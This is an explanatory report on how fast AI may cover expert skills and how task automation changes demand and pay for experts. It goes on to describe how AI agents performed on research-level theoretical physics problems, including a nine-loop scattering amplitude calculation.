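*Computing power and energy.* Much past progress came from larger training runs, and data centres already draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Growth cannot continue at the same rate forever. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 estimated that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed the previous decade's progress most, while halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. That counts against the idea that more AI labour alone could produce an intelligence explosion. The best reply is that better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis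 of candidate bottlenecks.

*Data.* Developers have already used much of the good writing that is publicly available. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Progress depends heavily on data, but much of the gain came from choosing and cleaning text better, which doesn't require people to write more. Models also create new data by practicing on problems whose answers can be checked. Neither method helps much with skills that people rarely record and cannot easily score.

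An AI system can test an idea about AI in half an hour, but a clinical trial takes years and a particle accelerator takes decades to build. The gains from faster AI research would therefore appear first in AI research itself, and much of science might be left waiting for results. A more capable system would plausibly need fewer trials, because it could learn more from each one and rule out bad ideas by simulation, as good scientists do. But this helps only where existing knowledge is enough to predict the outcome, and new experiments are most useful where it isn't.

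*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild them around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, limited by safety, regulation and the speed at which organisations learn. One reply is that this mostly concerns how quickly people use AI, and AI could cover nearly every skill long before most employers change. AI companies also adopt their own tools within days, so the delay is shortest where it matters for self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that some expert knowledge comes only from using a tool in real organisations, in which case slow adoption would delay coverage too.

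Slow feedback looks like the most serious of these obstacles to *full* coverage. More chips, cheaper experiments and better datasets can speed up learning when results come back quickly, but they help much less with a skill whose results take ten years to arrive. So AI may well match leading experts at most checkable desk work within a few years, and at the last few skills much later.

### What makes a forecast testable

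People who disagree about dates are often forecasting different events. These forecasts and measures differ on four points that affect the answer:

| Forecast or measure | Human standard | Share of skills | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Human workers | All | Cheaper than people | Not stated |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | Human workers | All | Cheaper than people | Implied by the example of surgeons |
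| *Forecasting AI Progress* | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Over 90% of O*NET tasks | Not stated | Included |
| METR's time horizon | Experts' working time | Software tasks | Not included | No |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Not stated | AI research, under human supervision | Not stated | No |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, comes closest to being testable because its standard stays the same as AI changes what people can do, and it uses an existing list of tasks. The share of tasks required matters because the last few per cent may take longer than all the rest. "Human workers" is too vague for specialists, since a system could beat the median physicist and still do worse than the physicists whose ideas shape the field. Without a limit on cost, a system that needs $1 million of computing per task would count as success, though nobody would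 use it.

A forecast also needs a success rate and somebody to judge the results. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2032, AI agents will complete at least 90% of O*NET's desk-based tasks for less than a professional's fee, and that blind reviewers will accept their work as often as the median professional's. For theoretical physics, they could separately forecast when reviewers, judging ten years after the choice, will rate an agent's choice of problems as highly as a leading theorist's.

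## How automating tasks changes the demand for experts

An accurate forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to predict how many experts employers will want to hire. Past automation shrank some occupations and enlarged others. Economists explain the difference by which tasks machines took over and how that changed the rest of the job.

### The task model

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira modelled production as a set of tasks, with firms giving each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Five years later Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted tasks by whether they follow explicit rules. As *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) summarises their argument, computers replace people at routine tasks and make people more useful at the others. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo then built the version of this task model that most economists now use.

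When a machine takes over one task in an occupation, workers lose the income from that task. This is the *displacement effect*. But the product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left over for other things, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. This is the *productivity effect*. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds that Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the creation of new tasks as a separate force, which can raise demand for labour while machines take over old tasks.

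Automation hurts workers most when the machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. If it does a $100 task for $95, workers lose the task and customers save $5. If it does the task for $3, workers still lose it, but customers have $97 to spend on other things, and some of that will pay for human work. Automation can also raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. This happens in the baseline version of the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), because output grows faster than wages.

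### A research project with invented numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a theoretical physics project takes 100 working days: 50 for calculation and reading, 20 for framing the question, 20 for checking and interpreting the results, and 10 for writing up. If AI makes the calculation and reading 50 times faster and the writing five times faster, those tasks take one day and two days. Framing and checking still take 40 days, so the project takes 43 days, about 2.3 times as fast as before.

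The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / (s₁/f₁ + s₂/f₂ + … + sₙ/fₙ)

Here s is the share of the original time a task took, and f is how many times faster the task has become. For this project, the sum in brackets is 0.5/50 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1/5 = 0.43.

Even if calculation, reading and writing took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times. Making the calculation 1,000 times faster instead of 50 times would save less than one more day, while halving the time for checking would save ten. Framing and checking have become *bottleneck tasks*, which limit the output of the whole project once the other tasks are fast.

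AI can also make a bottleneck worse, because physicists need longer to check an agent's calculation than their own. If checking took 40 days instead of 20, the project would take 63 days and the speed-up would drop to 1.6.

### How many projects people will pay for

If each project needs less than half as much expert time, the total amount of expert work depends on how many more projects somebody will pay for. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of demand*, e, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If expert time is the only cost, the cost of a project falls to 0.43 of what it was, the number of projects is multiplied by 0.43^(−e), and

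total expert time is multiplied by 0.43 × 0.43^(−e) = 0.43^(1 − e)

| Elasticity e | Number of projects | Total expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.66 times |
| 1 | 2.3 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 3.5 times | 1.5 times |

The better drill described earlier illustrates the low end. It leaves less work for drillers because customers want hardly any more holes. For the high end, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of coal in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, and people found so many new uses for the engines that coal consumption soared.

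Much academic research runs on a fixed budget, which behaves like e = 1. If a funding agency has money for 10,000 days of physicists' time, it will pay for 10,000 days whether that means 100 projects of 100 days or 233 projects of 43 days. It will pay for fewer days if computing takes part of the money. Suppose each 43-day project also uses computing that costs as much as seven days of a physicist's pay. Each project then costs the equivalent of 50 days, so the agency can fund 200 projects, which employ physicists for only 8,600 days. In general, if computing takes a share c of a fixed budget, expert time falls to 1 − c of its old level. In this example, e would have to be about 1.2 to keep the same number of physicists busy.

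Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for theoretical physics. If the field suddenly became more productive, governments might spend more on it, or they might decide that it needs less money.

The work can also change a lot even if the total stays the same. At e = 1, physicists still work 100 days for every 100 they worked before, but they spend about two of those days on calculation and reading instead of 50, and 93 on framing and checking instead of 40. A physicist whose main strength was calculation could struggle to find work, even though the field has as much paid work as before.

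### When one weak step spoils the result

The project formula counts days and ignores quality, which matters a great deal in research. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. He named the theory after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. If worker i preserves a fraction qᵢ of the product's possible value, then, leaving out the contribution of equipment,

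output per worker = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is what each worker would produce if everyone did every task perfectly. Small differences compound, as they do for an agent working through many steps. With ten tasks, workers who each preserve 99% of the value produce half as much again as workers who preserve 95%, and pay rises in proportion.

Multiplication also means that a worker's skill is worth more when the other steps go well. Kremer argues that this is why the best firms hire the best people for every role. If AI did nine steps of a project almost perfectly, it would therefore raise the value of a person who did the tenth well. Doing those steps badly would lower that value, because even a skilled interpretation of a wrong calculation is worth nothing.

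Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker with fewer tasks has more time for each. Imas spells out the arithmetic. A worker with h hours spreads them evenly over n tasks, and the quality of each task is a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, then

output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Take an invented job with four tasks and four days, in which the worker reaches quality 1 on each task by giving it one day:

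| Tasks given to machines | Output if machine quality is 0.8 | Output if machine quality is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 16 |

If the machines are slightly worse than the worker, output still more than doubles, because the worker can spend two days on each remaining task. If they are twice as good as the worker at everything, output is highest when the worker spends all four days on a single task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that the usual measures of exposure to AI overstate job losses. In a widely quoted example from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models.

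The table depends on quality rising in proportion to time. That may hold for careful checking, but it seems doubtful for framing, since spending 40 days on a question instead of 20 will not usually make the question twice as good. The table also leaves out wages. A firm might choose an output of 16 without the worker over 32 with one if the wage is more than the extra output is worth.

Workers are therefore most at risk when few of their tasks are left. Imas considers a task that would cost a firm $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm saves little, but if it is the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary. Imas accordingly worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants. A reader who commented on the article concluded that office workers may become steadily more valuable until their last task is automated,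 then lose their jobs very suddenly. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, says the effect on pay is hard to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker contributes more but the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

People may also lose tasks that they still do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and shows that a firm may hand AI an unbroken chain of them, including some that people do better. Suppose a person is better at checking an intermediate result, but an agent can finish all the steps on either side within minutes. The delay from stopping the agent, bringing the person up to date and restarting it could easily outweigh the benefit of the better check. The paper also finds, in data on existing automation,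 that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. This is a reason to think that framing a project, which happens at the start, is safer from automation than a check in the middle.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to entire economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of substitution, σ, that measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and endless amounts of some cannot compensate for a shortage of the rest. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks *weak links*. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share s of national income, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

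(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work at no cost. They put cognitive work at a third of income, and with their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by a little under a fifth.

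That is surprisingly little, partly because the formula assumes nothing else changed, which leaves the people who used to do the cognitive work idle. In the invented physics project, the whole gain comes from those people moving on to frame and check more projects. The formula better describes the immediate effect than what would happen after a decade of people changing jobs.

Computers are the best everyday evidence for weak links. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has fallen to about 3%. Computing became so plentiful that its price fell faster than its use grew. If calculation in physics goes the same way, spending will shift to whatever remains scarce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an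 example of something people must still do.

Weak links are often temporary, though, because tasks that are scarce today may later be automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of US productivity growth since 1950 depended on machines taking over additional tasks. In their simulations, growth speeds up slowly if AI continues past trends, but incomes explode around 2060 if the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry. Researchers disagree about whether bottlenecks rule out an earlier explosion. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

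### Whether the easy or the hard tasks go first

If framing and checking are the tasks left after automation, experts' pay will depend on how many people can do them. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine record-keeping that computers later took over. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' real hourly pay rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Over the same period, inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% and their number rose by 175%.

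In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. They assume that each worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do. Software took over the accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left them with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, so pay rose. The inventory clerks lost their most skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and were left with counting items and stocking shelves. Many more people could do those tasks, so more entered the job and pay fell. Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation had the same effect on taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets used to set them apart.

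Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its official description used words that are rare in ordinary English and typical of one field, and compared task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Where expertise requirements went up, wages tended to rise and employment to fall, and where they went down, wages tended to fall and employment to rise. Occupations whose total number of tasks grew tended to gain both jobs and pay. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because customers did not want much more accounting once it became cheap. But weak demand would normally hold pay down too, and the clerks' pay went up.

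Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that proofreading is a sideline for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant. Calculation in physics is similar. If AI takes over the calculations, professors keep the parts of their job that take longest to learn, which should make professors scarcer and better paid. For doctoral students, calculation is often the most expert thing they can do, and without it they must compete for work that needs either much less training or much more. Economists therefore look for early signs of an effect in the hiring of beginners.

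If AI learned to choose good problems before it could run a seminar or calm an anxious student, the job of professor would instead open to many more people and pay less. These predictions are extrapolated from the effects of rule-following computers, using data that end in 2018. They are much less certain for language models, which can take over both expert and simple tasks in the same year.

### Whether new tasks will keep appearing

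So far, people have found new work as machines took over old tasks. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not list "data scientist" as an occupation before 2018, and they reject the idea that there is a fixed stock of expertise to master. They also warn that the new work usually goes to people other than those who lost the old work. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers, and Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists whose diagnostic skill AI surpasses will become AI researchers.

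AI could learn the new tasks as well. In his newsletter *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Clark bets that AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are finding new advantages over them. Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason to think so in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which breaks work into pieces much smaller than the tasks in O*NET. On this view, a new occupation such as writing prompts for AI combines old mental operations, like reading an output and deciding whether to try again. If AI can do all the operations, inventing new combinations of them will not protect anyone for long.

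### Pay when machines can do almost everything

Full coverage, where machines can do every task, is the limiting case of the task model. Korinek and Suh work out what happens as machines approach it. They rank small pieces of work by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all of these pieces, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as technology improves.

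To illustrate their equations, again with invented numbers, suppose the economy has nine units of machine capacity for every unit of human labour, σ is 0.5, and a person working without machines produces 1.

| Share of work that machines can do | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines produce plenty of everything else and human work becomes the scarce input. After about 70% of tasks are automated, wages fall, because people crowd into so few tasks that their work is no longer scarce. At 90%, wages are back where they started, although output is ten times as high and people still do a tenth of the work. From then on, a worker is worth exactly as much as one unit of machine capacity.

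The turning point depends on how many machines there are. Wages fall to their lowest level when the share of work that machines can do equals machines' share of total capacity, which is 90% in this example. With 99 units of machine capacity for each unit of labour, the wage when machines can do 90% of the work would be about 30 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages do well as long as investors add machines faster than engineers automate new tasks.

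When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years, wages grow for a while and collapse before the end. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that if full automation takes five years, the collapse starts in year three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that stops short of the hardest tasks. Wages then fall sharply and recover once enough capital has accumulated. Wages can rise forever only if enough work always remains too complex for machines, and Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's finite capacity suggests a limit to how complex the work people do can be.

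Other models differ on whether workers keep a meaningful income. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), that depends on whether the tasks left to people disappear faster than better tools and surroundings raise their value. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the last tasks are automated slowly, but output can still explode while long-run wages stay flat.

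### Comparative advantage and the living wage

Some economists find reassurance in David Ricardo's 1817 theory of trade, which holds that two countries gain from trading even if one of them is better at producing everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe how this applies to AI. Computing power used for one task is unavailable for another, so leaving some work to people could be worthwhile even if AI were vastly better at all of it.

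Comparative advantage can leave a person with work to do, but it doesn't guarantee how much that work pays. Suppose a computer can do 100 calculations or write 10 grant reports in a day, while a person can do one calculation or write one report. The computer could do ten calculations in the time it takes to write one report, so a report is worth ten calculations. The person earns more by writing reports, making the value of ten calculations a day instead of one. If the computer improves and can write 100 reports a day, a report is worth only one calculation. The person still has work, but their pay falls by nine tenths.

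Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, generalizes this to a world in which AI can do all useful work and computing power keeps growing. He separates *bottleneck work*, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary work*, which need not. He expects machines to eventually do all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, because a growing economy cannot rely on a fixed number of people for work it needs more and more of. Supplementary work, which might include live performance and hospitality, could stay with people.

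In either case nobody earns more than it would cost to have a computer do their work. If a worker can do several things, the limit comes from whichever of them needs the most computing. For the physics calculations described earlier, the limit would be under $3 for a day's work, so physicists' pay would have to come from something that machines find much more expensive. Wages stay positive, but they no longer grow with the economy, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo extends the argument to science, where the pace of discovery comes to depend on computing power rather than on the number of scientists. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

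If computing power limits automation, pay adjusts gradually. If know-how is the limit, each task is automated as soon as someone finds a method. Workers whose skills are still needed then earn a premium, which disappears suddenly when their last task is automated. Theoretical physics looks much more like the second case, because a calculation costs only $3.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer. If a small, representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce output worth their old wages. If markets arrange production efficiently, this move cannot increase total output, so the group must already be producing at least that much in the AI economy. In the example above, the person who writes reports can go back to doing one calculation a day.

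This protects workers as a group, but a specialist who spent ten years learning something that a computer now does for a few dollars can lose heavily while others gain. The argument also assumes, as Restrepo acknowledges, that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. People need land and energy too, for food and housing. If a company will pay more to cover a field with solar panels for a data centre than a farmer can earn by growing wheat on it, bread becomes more expensive, and a wage that used to cover necessities may no longer be enough. People in the zone without AI would face the same prices. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed supply of such resources, growth eventually stalls and wages collapse.

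A positive wage does not protect workers if it is too low to live on. Farmers still had work for horses long after the tractor arrived, but they stopped keeping most of their horses once the work was worth less than the feed.

Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that even if it did not, the total of wages and land income would still rise. That helps people who own land. People who own nothing except their skills would depend on governments sharing the gains, and Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everyone.

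## Calculation in theoretical physics

A theory in physics is usually a compact set of equations, and theorists spend much of their time working out what those equations imply in particular situations. They might calculate how air swirls as it passes over a flat plate, what energies the electrons in a magnesium atom can have, or how likely two colliding particles are to turn into four others. Some of these calculations end in a formula, but many have no exact solution, so the theorist writes a program to find the answer numerically and then has to make sure the program can be trusted.

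Physics has long used skill at calculation to select students. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the problems in school competitions such as the International Physics Olympiad, graduate admission exams and doctoral qualifying exams. A student's first research project is often a calculation too. The supervisor changes something in a published result, and the student learns the literature and techniques needed to get the new answer. Calculation suits selection because examiners rarely disagree about whether an integral is right, though they may disagree about whether a student has good ideas.

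### Fifty unpublished problems

Chandra and colleagues tested whether AI agents have this skill at the level of current research. Raju coordinated the project with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind. The team asked experts for problems related to current research, each with a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors took a result from their notes that they had never published. More often they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters. The contributor could get the new answer by adjusting existing code, but anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it.

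The 50 problems cover eleven areas, including seven problems in quantum field theory, six in gravitation and cosmology, and only two in particle physics. In one, the agent must find the best strategies for two competing viruses that infect the same bacteria. In another, it must write a crystal simulation program from scratch. A problem that takes a world expert a day would take experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

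The team marked only numerical answers, because a formula can be written in many equivalent ways and an AI judge that had to recognise them all would make mistakes. When a problem's answer was a formula, the team added specific values to the problem. For example, one contributor asked how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The team specified the axion's mass and speed and the properties of the solid, so the answer became a pair of numbers.

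Each of five agents attempted every problem once with web search and once without it. The agents could write and run code in both cases and got no hints. They ran on ordinary cloud computers with 4 GB of memory and had eight hours for most problems.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Average cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
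| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

The cost for GLM-5.3 is based on list prices, but the team used a subscription, which cost $180 for all of its runs. With web search, Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved in either setting.

### Finding the Page time of a black string

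One problem concerns a black string, a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. As a black hole exchanges radiation with its surroundings, their entanglement entropy, a measure of how strongly the two are linked, grows at first but cannot grow forever. The moment it stops growing is called the Page time, after the physicist Don Page.

In some model universes, physicists can find this entropy by measuring the area of the smallest surface that satisfies certain conditions. Two kinds of surface compete here. One passes through the black string's horizon to the other side, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane, a membrane that forms an edge of the space, and its area stays the same. The smaller surface determines the entropy, so the entropy grows until

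area of the surface through the horizon = area of the surface ending on the brane

and the time at which this happens is the Page time.

The question was only two sentences long. It gave the angle of the branes, the number of dimensions (four) and the temperature, named the two kinds of surface to compare, and asked for the Page time. It explained none of the terms. Chandra and colleagues expected a solver to go through these steps:

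1. Find a paper, which Raju and Karch had written with others, that solves a similar problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite its equations for four dimensions. The surface always has two dimensions fewer than the space, so it goes from three-dimensional to two-dimensional, and the equations for its shape change too.
3. Solve the equations numerically. They break down at the ends of the surface, so the solver needs an approximate solution there. A "shooting" method handles the rest: guess how the surface starts out, follow it across, see how far it misses the other end, and adjust the guess.
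4. Compare the two areas to find the time at which they are equal.

Raju needed about a day to do this, starting from the original calculation. Before AI agents, only a few experts could have done it, and it would have taken them several days.

Astra and Opus found the right answer both with and without web search. Astra's attempt with web search cost $1.78. With web search, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the five-dimensional paper without changing them. Without it, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces, which would be right only in a three-dimensional space. An expert would spot either mistake quickly, but a program with the wrong formula can still run and print a number, so a user who doesn't know the field would have no warning.

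### Mistakes by people and by agents

Most of Astra's apparent errors were actually errors in the human solutions. Its initial score of nearly 90% suggests that four or five of the fifty human answers were wrong, compared with one of Astra's. The model was therefore more reliable than its answer key, though the comparison is rough because the contributors were writing up private results that no referee had checked. Writing a harder test of this kind will require more than one expert to solve each problem independently.

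No agent solved the one problem that Astra failed. The agents were given a curve and had to find a differential equation (an equation relating a quantity to its rate of change) that would produce it, using at most five terms and round-number coefficients. Drawing a curve from an equation is easy, but finding the equation from the curve means searching a huge number of possible equations. The contributor's equation was also unusual in containing fractional derivatives, which generalise the idea of a rate of change, and a term that depends on the quantity's value at an earlier time. Chandra and colleagues concede that this plays on the phrase "differential equation" and might seem unfair. They kept the problem because physicists sometimes have to infer a process from imperfect data and relax their starting assumptions.

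Astra spent 42 cents on this problem, less than on any other, so it probably stopped early. In a separate chat it guessed the two unusual ingredients but didn't search thoroughly for the right coefficients. Opus spent almost $17 on the same problem and also failed, so more effort alone didn't guarantee success.

### Why losing web search barely mattered

The five agents together gave 177 correct answers out of 250 with web search and 174 without. That difference is well within the noise for a test that was run only once.

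Many of these problems would be impossible for a person without a library. In one, the solver has to find two frequencies, given only the catalogue number of a paper on black holes and the values k = 1, m = 0 and n = 3. The problem doesn't define the letters, so the solver has to know the paper. Astra and Opus solved it without web access. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature and can reproduce its key formulas.

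GLM even did better without the web, but mostly by chance. In the run with web search, it made a sign error early in a chain of linked problems about atoms and crystals, and the error spread through all of them. The agents also had copies of the main papers for those problems, so losing the web hurt them less there. Web access seems to have hurt Opus in one case, where it took the starting conditions for a fluid problem from a related paper instead of from the question. It didn't make this mistake without the web.

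### How much the scores prove

Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. The answers were new and some might have been publishable, but the team told contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. The score therefore covers one stage of research, after someone has chosen a theory and turned a question about it into a calculation. Success is much rarer on problems that nobody has solved. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) reports a 14% solve rate for Astra on 82 such problems from the literature of mathematics and theoretical physics. Four AI models graded the answers without reference solutions, so even that figure could be too high.

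The sample has other weaknesses. The organisers invited experts they knew, and fields such as quantum field theory supply more hard problems with checkable answers than other fields do. Some contributors used AI tools while solving their problems, so an answer could have leaked into an AI company's data. Two questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the markers had to allow for more than one choice.

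Each agent had only one attempt per problem, so another run could give a somewhat different score. If the fifty problems were a random sample of such work, 49 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. No panel of physicists took the test under the same conditions, so the claim that the best agents match experts is based on the contributors' estimates of how long the work takes and on the mistakes in their solutions.

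None of this looks large enough to overturn the main finding. The more serious limitation in practice is that a physicist doing new research has no answer key, so even with an agent that is right 98% of the time, the physicist still has to find the one answer in fifty that is wrong.

### Earlier physics tests

Physicists had much less reason to worry about this in early 2025. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 57 new problems in high-energy theory and cosmology, ranging from undergraduate to research level. They tested models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which failed to solve most of the research-level problems, and concluded that the best models were still of limited use to researchers.

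CritPt, which appeared later that year, moved closer to real projects. Epoch AI describes it as the work of more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions. It has 71 challenges, each modelled on a beginner's research project, and also splits them into about 190 smaller tasks to show where a model goes wrong. PRL-Bench followed in 2026. According to Chandra and colleagues, these earlier collections mix research-level problems with simpler ones, and most other evaluations don't let agents use all the tools a physicist would have.

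The scores on some of these tests may be too low. Chandra and colleagues think their problems are harder on average than CritPt's, yet agents do better on them. Broken evaluations are one possible explanation. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found them when they had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, and also found that models were close to the maximum score.

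Raju's test followed the same path faster. About six months before its results came out, a leading model failed the first problem he gave it. In September 2026 the best models were solving about 60% of the problems collected so far, and by October the test was saturated, with the top score too high to leave room for improvement. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version.

Other groups are now testing more than the final number. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems based on reproducing published theoretical work and 43 that require extending it, because a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. Tools helped more there than web search did for Raju's team. DeepSeek and Qwen models each solved nine more of the 43 extension problems with tools than without. The two results are compatible, because the agents in Raju's test could always run code, which may be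 the tool that matters most.

### The nine-loop calculation

In an August 2026 post on the blog 4 gravitons, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, the science writer and former theorist Matt von Hippel set AI companies a challenge. He said he would start to worry when AI solved one of the big outstanding problems in his old field, scattering amplitudes, which are the formulas that give the probability of each outcome when particles collide. One problem he named was whether N = 8 supergravity produces infinities at seven loops, which is part of the question that stalled Hawking's favourite theory in the 1980s. Another was calculating the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory.

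Theorists calculate an amplitude as a series of ever finer corrections, and they measure how far they have gone in loops. Most calculations stop at two or three loops. Physicists try out methods on N = 4 super-Yang–Mills, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Lance Dixon's group at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory extended the calculation of its six-particle amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

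Each loop is much harder than the last. The answer at L loops can be encoded as a list of "words", each 2L letters long and spelled with a nine-letter alphabet, with a coefficient for every word. The number of possible words is

9^(2L)

or about 1.9 quadrillion at eight loops and 150 quadrillion at nine. Dixon and others deal with this by a method called the bootstrap. They start from all the functions that could possibly be the answer and use physical requirements to eliminate candidates until one is left. For example, the amplitude has to behave in a known way when two particles travel almost parallel to each other. At eight loops Dixon's team used a shortcut. *An eight loop amplitude* explains that they translated most of the answer from a different quantity that was already known at eight loops, then resolved the few remaining ambiguities.

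The nine-loop calculation needed neither a great deal of computing power nor a new technique to avoid it, though von Hippel had expected it to need one or the other. Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, in a one-sentence prompt and afterwards asked only for progress reports every few hours. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that the model ran for several days and used the bootstrap in two independent ways. The two calculations agreed on more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Each cost about $1,000 to $2,000, and Dixon then verified the result independently. Part of the answer has 30 billion terms when written out, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026).

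Doing the calculation by two routes is a good substitute for checking it against a known answer. If each route had a 2% chance of going wrong, and the mistakes were independent, both would go wrong only about once in 2,500 attempts, and they would hardly ever give the same wrong coefficients. Agreement gives less protection against a misunderstanding that affects both routes, which is why Dixon's check matters.

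Von Hippel told the story in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website. In a follow-up on 4 gravitons, *It Got to My Field* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had paid him for his time and that he had not seen the model's logs. He found the account believable, partly because other scientists can try similar problems with the same model. He also played down the result, calling the method "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers" and noting that another group had obtained most of the answer at around the same time with much less help from AI. He thought the calculation was far easier than a Millennium Prize problem, though also far cheaper.

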